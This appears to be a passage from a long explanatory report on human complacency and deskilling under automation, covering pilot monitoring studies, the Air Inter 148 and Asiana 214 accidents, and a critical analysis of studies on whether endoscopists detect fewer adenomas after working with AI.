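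Pilots with nothing to do besides monitor reported unrelated thoughts 43% of the time, compared with 10% when they were busy. Their minds wandered as often at the start of a flight as later on. Casner and Schooler attribute this to experience, since the pilots already knew how rarely the task would require their attention, while novices in a laboratory have to learn this.

The pilots also seem to have chosen when to let their minds wander. During an approach, 32 of their 38 wandering thoughts came while they were waiting for the controller's next instruction, and their callouts did not suffer. An arrival offers few such breaks, because each assigned altitude follows directly on the last. During arrivals, pilots who next reported an unrelated thought had made 68% of their callouts, against 91% for pilots who reported thinking about the flight. This link is uncertain because the experimenter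 asked about their thoughts up to two minutes after the callout. Answers given before a callout did not predict whether the pilot would make it.

With the automation at its highest level, the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring are both watching the same machine. Each of the 16 pilots took both roles, and they reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time as the pilot flying and 41% as the pilot monitoring. Simply being responsible for the aircraft seems to have kept them more involved.

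Missing a callout is a milder error than missing a failure, since a pilot can read the altitude and forget to say it. Casner and Schooler linked 23 of the 35 missed callouts to interruption, wandering thoughts or both, and could not explain the other 12. Their title overstates their result, since the pilots still made three callouts in four.

### Experience and instruction

Casner and Schooler's pilots had flown for thousands of hours and still had lapses in monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They concluded that automation bias also affects both groups, that it occurs in teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

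On their account, the two problems overlap because both depend on attention. A complacent pilot looks too seldom, while a biased one may look at the machine's advice but give too little weight to information that contradicts it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate the two by the kind of automation error that exposes them. Missing advice exposes complacency, because nothing prompts the person to look. Bias appears when people follow wrong advice, as when clinicians drop a correct diagnosis after AI contradicts them.

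"Cannot be prevented" is a strong conclusion, and it applies to the kinds of training that researchers had tried by 2010. Practice with automation that works will mostly teach people that it works. The 1993 experiment gives some reason to think that practice in which the automation fails would help.

*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), a commentary, goes further and calls perfect sustained attention theoretically impossible for people. That may be true, but an airline still needs to know whether a crew will catch 60% of failures or 95%. *Mission Impossible?*, a UC Santa Barbara news story about the 2015 study, reports that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers however carefully employers select or train them. Casner and Schooler were less certain. Their pilots had shown some control over when their minds wandered, and Casner and Schooler raised the possibility that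 employers could select for that ability or teach it.

### Whose fault is complacency?

"Complacent" sounds like a judgment of character, and critics say investigators use the word too readily. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a 2000 warning by Moray and Inagaki: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". The fault may instead lie in the design of the system. The article also reports the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones's argument that researchers do not agree on what complacency is. She would have investigators ask whether people perceived the risk and, if so, whether they accepted it.

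Britain's railways show why complacency is hard to judge. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the accidents and near misses it examined among track workers going back to 2005. Aerossurance notes that a figure like this depends on how consistently people apply the category. In one near miss, in May 2015, a team walked back along a line that was still open to trains. They had done the same walk earlier that day without trouble, and nobody would have called them complacent if no train had come.

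Hindsight also distorts judgments of how well pilots monitor automation. Investigators study the minute in which a pilot wasn't looking and something failed, but never see the many similar minutes without a failure. To show that the pilot checked too little, they need a standard for how much checking would have been right.

*A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* proposes a standard for how operators should monitor automation. It models a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and calculates how an ideal operator would divide attention. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier experimental data, people using automation of constant, high reliability monitored it less well than the ideal operator, so the charge of complacency in that task did not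 rest on hindsight alone. The result depends on the penalties the researchers assigned to looking and to missing something, which are much harder to set for a real cockpit.

Even where the label fits, the criticism is right about what to do next, because telling a monitoring pilot to try harder doesn't change the pilot's job. In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler suggested that pilots' wandering thoughts might be a rational response to cockpit design. Engineers had automated most of the work very reliably, and pilots had little guidance on how to monitor it. The gap between 21% and 41% supports this, because the same people watched the same automation and only their job differed.

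### What might keep people watching

Airlines can give pilots more detailed instructions for monitoring. Sumwalt proposed in 2003 that crews follow set monitoring procedures and track a fuller list of flight values. Altitude callouts are already such a procedure, and pilots in the 2015 study missed a quarter of them while an experimenter watched. The pilots might have noticed less without callouts, but the study had no comparison group that flew without them.

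Conversation between pilots has better support as a remedy. Casner found that pilots who used advanced navigation equipment lost track of where they were. In a 2006 follow-up, he found that even perfunctory talk about their position and next destination reversed the effect. Such talk takes almost no effort, but it has to come at the right time, since pilots who were busy talking or handling equipment when a callout was due missed more than half of those callouts.

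Reminders and automatic checks might make pilots less engaged. Palmer and Degani found this risk with extra automation when they tried electronic checklists in 1991. In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler suggested automation that gives the pilot a small task when all is going well, but they did not test it.

Another way to prevent complacency is to return control to the operator from time to time. Experiments had already established that this can work, according to the 2000 paper *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. The paper presents a computer model, based on simple networks of connected units, that reproduces this effect and the benefit of varying the automation's reliability. The model offers an explanation of the earlier results but does not test them again. Returning control would also give pilots some of the hand-flying practice they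 lack.

Simulated failures can make checking more worthwhile by giving pilots more faults to find. In the invented example, planting a false fault in one of every 100 checks would raise the number of faults in 10,000 checks from one to about 100, so a pilot who kept looking would usually find one within a week or month. The dot experiment supports this approach, because performance declined less when targets were more frequent. Planted faults have to resemble real ones, or people will learn to spot only the planted kind. Planting one in the air could also cause an accident. Simulators avoid that danger, but pilots in a simulator expect something to fail, and rehearsing instrument faults in refresher training made no difference in the hand-flying study.

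Some researchers have tried to strengthen attention itself. In a 2010 experiment, intensive meditation training improved people's performance on a sustained attention task. In another, published in 2015, researchers improved attention by using brain scans to detect lapses and adjusting the task's difficulty in response. Casner and Schooler considered meditation one of the less practical options for airlines, and pilots cannot use a brain scanner in a cockpit.

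## What new skills do automated cockpits demand, and do pilots acquire them?

Watching the automation helps only if the pilot understands what it is doing, and pilots of older airliners had much less to understand. The new skills may make up for the lost ones. A pilot who has grown rusty at navigating by radio beacon may have become expert at running the flight computer, and so be as good at today's job as her predecessors were at theirs. This argument for reskilling holds only if pilots actually learn the new skills and those skills are enough without the old ones.

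### What automation added to the job

Pilots of airliners such as the Boeing 707 and 727 navigated by radio beacons, as Casner and colleagues' pilots had to when they flew without their flight computer, and the autopilot could follow the course they set. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers wrote for the FAA, contrasts this with modern practice. Pilots now type the route into the flight computer or receive it ready-made, and the autopilot can follow it in height as well as across the ground. Pilots made entry errors on the old equipment too, such as tuning the wrong frequency, but people called those navigation errors, even when the autopilot was flying.

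Pilots also have to choose how much of the flying to automate. In a descent, a pilot can let the flight computer manage the whole path, as most of Casner and Schooler's 747 pilots did. She can also set a heading, a speed and a rate of descent on a panel, or fly by hand. The computer saves work as long as the plan doesn't change. If a controller changes it close to the airport, turning a knob may take less attention than typing a new route. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that late changes from controllers can add to a crew's workload and lead to errors with these systems.

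Each autopilot mode holds something different constant. Altitude hold keeps the aircraft level, while vertical speed mode keeps it climbing or descending at a chosen rate. The pilot orders some mode changes, and the system makes others by itself, for instance when the aircraft nears the altitude the crew selected. Mode awareness means knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do next. Each pilot's main screen shows the active modes, but in small letters and numbers that the pilot has to look at directly and decode.

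Finally, two pilots have to divide this work. The French airline Air Inter required its crews to announce mode changes aloud, which let the second pilot check each one, but one crew did not announce them on 20 January 1992.

### Air Inter 148

Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg that evening with 96 people on board. It was dark and cloudy, and both pilots were new to the aircraft. The captain had flown the A320 for only 162 of his 8,806 hours, and the co-pilot had 61 hours on it. They had planned to follow radio beams to one end of the runway and then circle to land from the other. The controller warned them that they might have to wait for three departing aircraft, so the captain decided to approach from the other side instead. The aircraft was too high and too fast to go straight in, so he chose the full procedure, in which the crew fly away from the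 airport and then turn back towards it. On this approach, the crew had to manage the descent themselves and check their height against their distance from a beacon. They began the descent about seven minutes later.

The approach called for a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. A320 pilots set the descent with one knob and read the setting in one small window, which showed degrees in flight path angle mode and hundreds of feet per minute in vertical speed mode. A button switched between the modes. According to the FAA's accident summary, *Airbus A320-111*, a descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and one of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

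An aircraft's rate of descent is its ground speed multiplied by the tangent of its descent angle. The investigators put the ground speed at 170 knots, or about 17,200 feet per minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577, so the correct rate was about 990 feet per minute.

| At 170 knots over the ground | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the window | -3.3 | -33 |
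| Rate of descent | about 990 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Angle of descent | 3.3 degrees | about 11 degrees |
| Time to fall from 5,000 to 2,620 feet | about 2 minutes 24 seconds | about 43 seconds |

The flight recorder logged a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. Aviation Safety Network gives 800 feet per minute as the correct rate, but that would fit a ground speed of about 137 knots, well below the aircraft's actual speed. Just under a minute after the crew started down from 5,000 feet, the aircraft hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, killing 87 people.

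The recorder did not log which mode the autopilot was in, so the investigators simulated the descent in both modes, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). In flight path angle mode, even the steepest angle a pilot could select, 9.9 degrees, produced only about 3,050 feet per minute. The elevator also jolted slightly as the autopilot neared its target. The simulation predicted this jolt at 2,250 feet per minute in vertical speed mode and at 1,965 in flight path angle mode, and on the accident flight it came at about 2,250. The commission concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode.

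The commission could not establish why. The captain may have forgotten to change modes, or pressed an identical button next to the right one. Or he may have meant to use vertical speed mode and dialled 3.3 out of habit, because he had just read that number out in his briefing, in which case he knew the mode but entered the wrong value. The commission thought a fault in the control panel very improbable. Air Inter's procedures called for flight path angle mode before the last turn, and the commission suggested that the captain had put off the change because the other setting made it easier to follow the controller's headings.

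Neither pilot caught the first error, whatever it was, although there were several signs. The vertical speed reading turned amber, and its pointer stayed at the end of the scale until the crash. The co-pilot called out the height at which they should pass the beacon, but not the minimum height at nine nautical miles, where the aircraft was already about 550 feet too low. The captain noticed that the aircraft was speeding up and extended the airbrakes, which addressed the speed but not its cause. Both pilots were absorbed in lining up with the runway, because the last turn had left them to one side of the approach track. Their map showed their sideways position in detail but had nothing comparable for height.

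In *Steps Taken and Additional Recommendations*, the commission estimated that pilots need about a year of active flying on a new-generation aircraft to understand it fully. Neither pilot had flown such an aircraft before the A320. Three months after the crash, Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who each had fewer than 300 hours on the A320, or fewer than 500 if they had little earlier experience. Such a rule is based on the idea that pilots only begin reskilling in a training course and finish on ordinary flights, beside someone who already knows the aircraft.

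In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the commission argued that the control by its nature encouraged mix-ups, and said it could not rule out a repeat at any level of training. During the manufacturer's approval tests, observers on 50 real and 20 simulated flights had recorded 97 crew errors and traced none of them to a confusing presentation of the modes, but the crews who flew these tests were familiar with the aircraft. The A320's window later showed a vertical speed of that size as "-3300", which is hard to mistake for an angle.

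### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 flown by the South Korean airline Asiana hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco, and three people died. Casner and Schooler cited this accident as a failure to notice falling airspeed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) also explained why the automation had let the speed fall.

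The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected a mode called flight level change, in which the autopilot climbs or descends to the altitude the crew have set. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, they had set 3,000 feet in case they needed to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that, so it started to climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. According to the NTSB, this put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed. He lowered the nose to get back to the right path.

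The NTSB found that the pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and a third pilot observing all missed the change to HOLD. The engines stayed at idle as the aircraft passed through the correct path at about 500 feet, descending at 1,200 feet per minute. The pilot monitoring called out the speed and added power only at 90 feet and 110 knots.

The crew kept relying on the autothrottle to protect their speed after it had stopped doing so. The NTSB's statement of probable cause, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, lists the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" alongside the crew's poor monitoring. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", according to Military Aerospace's *NTSB* (2014).

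The crew's handling of the flight directors shows how pilots can learn a system only partly. A 777's autothrottle resets to controlling speed when the autopilot and both flight directors are off. NTSB slides describe an informal practice of switching the flight directors off and on again, which the 777 manuals did not mention. On this approach the two were never off at the same time, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD. A pilot who has learned the steps without the logic behind them cannot easily tell when doing only some of them will not work.

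Inexperience explains only part of this. The pilot flying had more than 9,000 hours in total but only 43 on the 777, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). The instructor beside him had 3,200 hours on the type, far more than either Air Inter pilot had on the A320, and he missed the change too. He may have understood HOLD but not looked. The NTSB also found that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described these systems inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. Pilots can fly an aircraft for thousands of hours without learning a rule that seldom matters and that nobody explained to them.

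### How pilots do in simulators

Accidents cannot show how common such gaps are. In an experiment published in 1994, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, tested airline pilots on simulated flights that included difficult moments with the flight computer. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but they had gaps in their understanding that could cause trouble in unusual situations with little time to think.

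In 2000 Sarter and Woods published a similar study on the A320, whose systems act more independently. Pilots still made mode errors, and the automation still surprised them. They also seemed to have more opportunities to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something they did not want. This suggests that automation can become harder to supervise as it becomes more capable.

In a 2007 eye-tracking study by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, 20 experienced pilots flew a one-hour scenario with challenging automation events in a full Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight values, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the display of modes. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, or notice when the mode changed by itself. At other times they read the display but did not work out what the mode meant for the aircraft.

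These failures have different remedies. Airlines can drill pilots who don't look at the mode display to check it after every selection, but that won't help a pilot who reads HOLD and doesn't know that it leaves the speed unprotected. The study used only 20 pilots and a deliberately difficult scenario, so we can't infer from it how often pilots miss mode changes on an ordinary flight. But these pilots were experienced and knew the aircraft, so it is hard to blame their errors on inexperience.

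### Training guidance since the 1990s

After a crash at Nagoya in Japan and other accidents and incidents, the FAA (1996) studied how crews use automation. Many airlines later put more emphasis on mode awareness in training. The PARC/CAST working group, whose members included Sarter and Woods, revisited the subject using accident and incident reports, observations of normal flights and interviews with manufacturers and airlines. It found in 2013 that pilots were still confusing modes and making errors with the flight computer. They sometimes relied too much on automation and hesitated to intervene. If one pilot made a wrong entry and the other missed it, the aircraft could fly far off its path.

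The working group also concluded that the time, methods and content of training "may not provide" the knowledge and judgment that pilots need, and that some instructors might lack the experience to teach them. This caution is appropriate, because the group's evidence did not come from testing pilots before and after different kinds of training. The group acknowledged that most safety data describe things that went wrong, which makes it hard to see how often pilots use automation well. It found that pilots frequently deal with risks before they become serious, and that the airline accident rate was the lowest ever.

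A low accident rate is not in itself evidence of good mode awareness. The working group credited terrain warning systems and approach procedures that guide the descent with greatly reducing the risk of flying a sound aircraft into the ground. Terrain warnings protect a crew that has chosen the wrong mode, but they do not improve its mode awareness. The earlier type of warning system already existed in 1992, but Air Inter had not installed it on its A320s, and French rules did not require it.

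For the near term, the working group recommended better training and procedures for mode awareness. For the longer term, it wanted designers to reduce the number and complexity of modes and show mode changes more clearly. It also advised airlines to base their policies on flight-path management instead of automation. Flight-path management means controlling the aircraft's path, height and speed, whether a pilot or the autopilot is moving the controls. Under such a policy, the Air Inter crew would have focused on whether the aircraft was on a path to the runway, and checking the mode would have been one way to tell.

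The FAA took up the same idea in its 2022 guidance, *Flightpath Management*, which covers monitoring and automation management as well as hand-flying. Much of the other guidance has been about the older skills. Leonidov lists a European bulletin on manual flying in 2013, an American alert in 2017 that encouraged pilots to disconnect the autopilot when it was safe, and mandatory training since 2019 in recovering an aircraft from a dangerous attitude. The European bulletin of 2025 is also about manual flying. Regulators seem to have worried more about pilots losing old skills than about pilots failing to learn new ones.

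Mode problems have continued. In 2019 an Atlas Air cargo flight crashed after someone in the cockpit accidentally activated the go-around mode, the setting for abandoning a landing. The first officer became disoriented and put the aircraft into a steep dive, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Pilot Performance In Atlas Air Crash*. He had concealed a record of poor performance in training, so the accident is weak evidence about how well airlines teach pilots in general.

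### Do the new skills replace the old ones?

Pilots learn to use automation well enough for ordinary flights, but the evidence is much less reassuring about unusual modes and changes the system makes by itself. The size of the problem is hard to estimate because neither accident reports nor small simulator studies can show what share of pilots understand their aircraft's modes.

Airlines test the new skills in some form. Leonidov writes that simulator assessments often emphasise proper management of the automation, while the checks made every six to twelve months on ordinary flights mostly assess teamwork and whether the crew follow standard procedures. A pilot could pass these checks by making the right selections in familiar situations. Examiners would learn more about a pilot's mode awareness by stopping the simulator and asking her what the automation will do next.

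None of the simulator studies tested the same pilots again years later, so we can only guess how well pilots retain mode awareness. They use the common modes on nearly every flight, which should keep that knowledge fresh. The combination of settings that left Asiana's throttles at idle may come up only once in several years, so pilots' memory of what it does probably fades, as memory for procedures did in the 1971 simulator study.

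The accidents also suggest that the new skills depend on the old ones. To see that the autopilot is doing the wrong thing, a pilot needs to know roughly what the aircraft should be doing. On a slope of 3.3 degrees, the correct rate of descent is roughly six feet per minute for every knot of ground speed. A pilot who knew that rule would have expected about 1,000 feet per minute over Strasbourg and recognised 3,300 as wrong, even if she had never thought about the mode. The commission found that the crew's A320 training had focused more on automatic approaches and equipment failures than on the kind of approach they flew that night. Such approaches are also too rare in service to provide much practice.

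At San Francisco the basic skill was monitoring airspeed and engine power. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing* reports that the pilot flying told investigators he was "very concerned" about landing by eye, since construction work had put some of the runway's equipment out of service. A pilot who doubts his ability to fly an approach has more reason to trust the autothrottle and is less likely to notice when it stops controlling airspeed.

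The decline in mental skills that Casner and colleagues inferred from their 747 pilots is more serious because a supervisor needs the same skills to check a flight computer. Losing them would weaken her supervision of the automation as well as her ability to fly without it.

Having the old skills does not give pilots the new ones, however. The pilots flying in these two accidents had each flown more than 8,000 hours, nearly all on other aircraft, and had not learned from them how their new aircraft's automation would behave. Better basic flying might still have saved either flight, but only after the automation had begun doing something the crew did not intend.

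## Do doctors detect less on their own after working with AI?

Casner's study of Boeing 747 pilots had no baseline, but a study of doctors at four Polish clinics did. The doctors had worked for years without AI before receiving it on known dates in late 2021. They still did about half of their examinations without it, and in those they found fewer precancerous growths than before they had AI.

The examination was colonoscopy, in which a specially trained doctor, called an endoscopist, guides a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the camera back. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove any they find. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the video as it is recorded and marks suspicious spots on the screen.

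The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. It is a useful measure of skill because patients of doctors with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But it also depends on who the patients are. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. So ADR can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer of their patients have them.

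### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from roughly the three months before clinics introduced AI software with examinations from the three months after. The clinics were part of a larger trial in which the date determined whether cancer screening patients were examined with AI, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study covers patients who came for other reasons, such as symptoms or follow-up, and were examined under whatever setting applied that day.

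Nineteen endoscopists did the examinations. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
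| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unassisted ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and reason for referral, Budzyń and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The odds of finding an adenoma (the number of patients in whom one was found divided by the number in whom none was) were therefore 31% lower after the doctors had worked with AI. From a starting ADR of 28.4%, that is a fall to about 21.5%, close to the unadjusted figure.

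Most of the doctors did worse than before, and four did better. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* reports that 15 of the 19 did worse, but Budzyń and colleagues give no such count. Their chart of individual results leaves out four doctors who did fewer than ten examinations in one of the periods.

Some readers have mistaken the study for a randomised trial because it took place inside one. A 2026 review by Heudel, Crochet and Filori wrongly cites it as "a multicenter randomized trial". Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the software was introduced, and Budzyń and colleagues call their study observational. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes the design correctly and classes the result as a "signal", his term for a finding from a single study or from a design open to other explanations.

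### Did the AI cause the fall?

News coverage has tended to assume that working with AI caused the decline in doctors' unaided detection. Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* has a causal headline, but its text describes only a link between AI support and skill loss. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, wrote that AI-driven deskilling is starting to happen in medicine.

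The results with the software on are a problem for this reading. If the software helps doctors and their own ability had not changed, they should have found more adenomas with it than they did before it arrived. Instead, their ADR was lower, 25.3% against 28.4%, although chance could explain the difference. Across all 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, the ADR was 24.0%.

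The doctors' ADR without AI fell by about 6 points after they began working with it. Some or all of that drop could be lost skill, and the rest could come from other changes, such as different patients. If those other changes affected all days equally, the software raised ADR by about 3 points when it was on. The doctors may have lost six points of ability, half of which the software restored, or they may have lost none and seen patients with fewer adenomas. Clinics without the software would have shown how much of the drop came from other changes, but the study included none.

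Results from elsewhere narrow the range a little. In the largest study of CADe in routine use, the ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 US Veterans hospitals that received the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 hospitals without them, a net gain of about 4.9 points (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Introducing AI changes the ADR on AI days by *h* − *s*. For this not to be negative in Poland, *s* would have to be 3 or less, and other changes would then account for at least half of the fall.

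A German trial that randomised 914 patients found a much smaller benefit. heise online reports an ADR of 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. All ten doctors had done more than 10,000 colonoscopies, so they may have had little room to improve. The Polish clinics used a different product, so neither result shows what the software did there, but together they make it less likely that it lowered detection while doctors were using it.

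Budzyń and colleagues also concluded from their figures that trials may overstate the benefit of CADe. In most of these trials, the same doctors examine some patients with CADe and some without. If working with AI makes them worse on their own, they will detect less in the comparison group than they otherwise would. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites 44 randomised trials with a combined ADR of 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without. This gain of 8 percentage points is larger than the gain in the Veterans hospitals. Lost skill in the comparison groups could explain the difference, but so could keener doctors in the trials or hospital doctors sometimes not using the devices. Zhou considers the hypothesis hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the comparison groups had already worked with AI.

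### Patients, workload and chance

On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme until December. The clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of eligible examinations rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, even though the later count excludes the first 100 at each clinic.

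Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work might have left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but these counts leave out screening examinations, which had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the counts did. Zhou points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back. Without it, nobody can tell whether the doctors hurried.

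A change in the patients is harder to rule out as an explanation. The clinics had no recorded reason for the examination for 35.1% of the earlier patients and 39.8% of the later ones, and statistical adjustment cannot correct for unrecorded differences. People taken off a waiting list may well have been less likely to have adenomas. The recorded differences in age and sex explain little of the drop. The median age fell from 62 to 59, but for age alone to lower the ADR by six points, about 29% of all patients would have had to move from the older group to the younger one, far more than a three-year shift in the median implies. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised the ADR by about half a point.

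The fall also varied widely between clinics. Budzyń and colleagues published each clinic's results for the earlier period and for the whole study, and subtracting the first from the second gives the later results.

| Clinic | ADR before | Unassisted ADR after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
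| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The ADR fell most at the two clinics where it started highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. With about 200 patients, chance can move a clinic's ADR by six or seven points either way, so Clinic 3's ADR may have been unusually high that autumn. Regression to the mean can explain why the ADR fell more at some clinics than at others, but it explains the overall fall only if the four clinics' combined ADR also started unusually high by chance. Without Clinic 3, the ADR went from 24.7% to 20.2%, a fall that chance could explain. But leaving out the clinic with the largest fall always makes the remaining fall smaller, and the ADR fell at all four clinics.

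The fall also varied between doctors. The ADR of the five women dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Much of the evidence for deskilling therefore comes from five doctors who began with a high average ADR.

The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, in the later period (0.063 per colonoscopy) as in the earlier one (0.062). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. So the missing adenomas were the less dangerous ones, which are often small and easy to overlook. This could be because the doctors searched less carefully or because the patients had fewer adenomas. The steady rate of advanced adenomas is only mildly reassuring, because they were so rare that the doctors could have been missing almost half of them without the study detecting it.

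One other figure is weak evidence that the patients changed rather than the doctors. Doctors who search less thoroughly should also find fewer adenomas in patients who have several. Among patients with at least one detected adenoma, the average number found was 1.91 before and 1.92 after, though the study could have missed a modest drop.

### Lost skill or changed habits?

Even if AI caused some of the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The number of examinations supports him. The 19 doctors did 648 colonoscopies without the software in the later period, against 795 in the earlier one. They were still practising, unlike pilots who had not navigated by beacon for years.

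A change of habit could affect detection through attention. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Troya and others in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when CADe was on. In correspondence about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov took this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching the bowel themselves. But the experiment measured doctors while they had the software, and detection in the Polish study fell on days when they knew it was off, so they would have had to carry the habit over to those days. Marcin Romańczyk, a co-author of the Polish study, said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or examined differently, according to *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz. The team also did not test whether the fall was reversible, as it might be after a reminder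 if only habits had changed, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more optimistic interpretation in a letter from the same correspondence, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors reallocate their skills when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. An endoscopist who trusts the software to spot growths might spend more effort exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They write that the Polish results show this "is already happening", but Budzyń and colleagues measured no skill that might have improved in exchange.

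Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods with the software off. Measuring separately is sound whatever caused the fall in detection. The Polish study does not support scheduling periods with the software off, because the doctors there already worked without it about half the time, and if AI did make them worse, that much practice did not prevent it.

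Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied that their study was meant "to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions". They agreed with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the effect might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see and that the study's ADR did not count. In *Reply to Lei et al*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026) have since argued that some loss of skill may be acceptable. They compare AI to the calculator, which may weaken people's arithmetic but frees them for harder work, though they want doctors to protect life-critical skills such as resuscitation. Such a loss is worth accepting if people do better overall with the tool, but in the Polish figures the doctors' ADR was lower than at the start even when the software was on.

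### Three years in a Japanese hospital

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It covered one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed CADe in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. From 5,717 eligible patients, Okumura and colleagues selected two groups of 2,356 with similar recorded characteristics. They classed doctors as high detectors if their ADR had been at least 25% before the hospital installed the software, and as low detectors otherwise.

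They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that makes a gradual change easy to see. In a common version, the researcher sets a target, say an ADR of 25%, and goes through a doctor's examinations in order, adding 0.75 for each one that finds an adenoma and subtracting 0.25 for each one that doesn't. A doctor exactly on target finds adenomas in 25 of 100 examinations, which adds 18.75 and subtracts 18.75, so her line stays level. At the Polish doctors' earlier rate of 28.4%, the line would climb by 3.4 points per 100 examinations. At 22.4%, it would fall by 2.6. A bend in the line suggests when performance changed, which a single before-and-after comparison cannot show.

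An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the method "independent of sample size", but the method needs a long series of examinations. Over 100 examinations, chance typically moves the total by about four points, enough to hide a fall of 2.6. Over 1,000 examinations, the same decline would lower the total by 26 points, while chance would typically move it by about 14. A three-year study can provide a long series more easily than a three-month one.

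In Japan, high detectors improved faster than before on examinations without CADe, and low detectors stayed about the same. In Poland, by contrast, ADR fell most at the clinics where it started highest. Regression to the mean should also have pulled down the rates of Japan's high detectors, which makes their improvement more striking.

However, the Japanese study shares the main weakness of the Polish one. Its doctors worked in both kinds of room, so it had no group that never used the software. Improvement for other reasons over the three years may have hidden a small loss. The study also covered a single hospital and left out beginners, and according to the editorial, the team included developers of the CADe system. The editorial is wrong that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, because the Polish study had no inexperienced ones.

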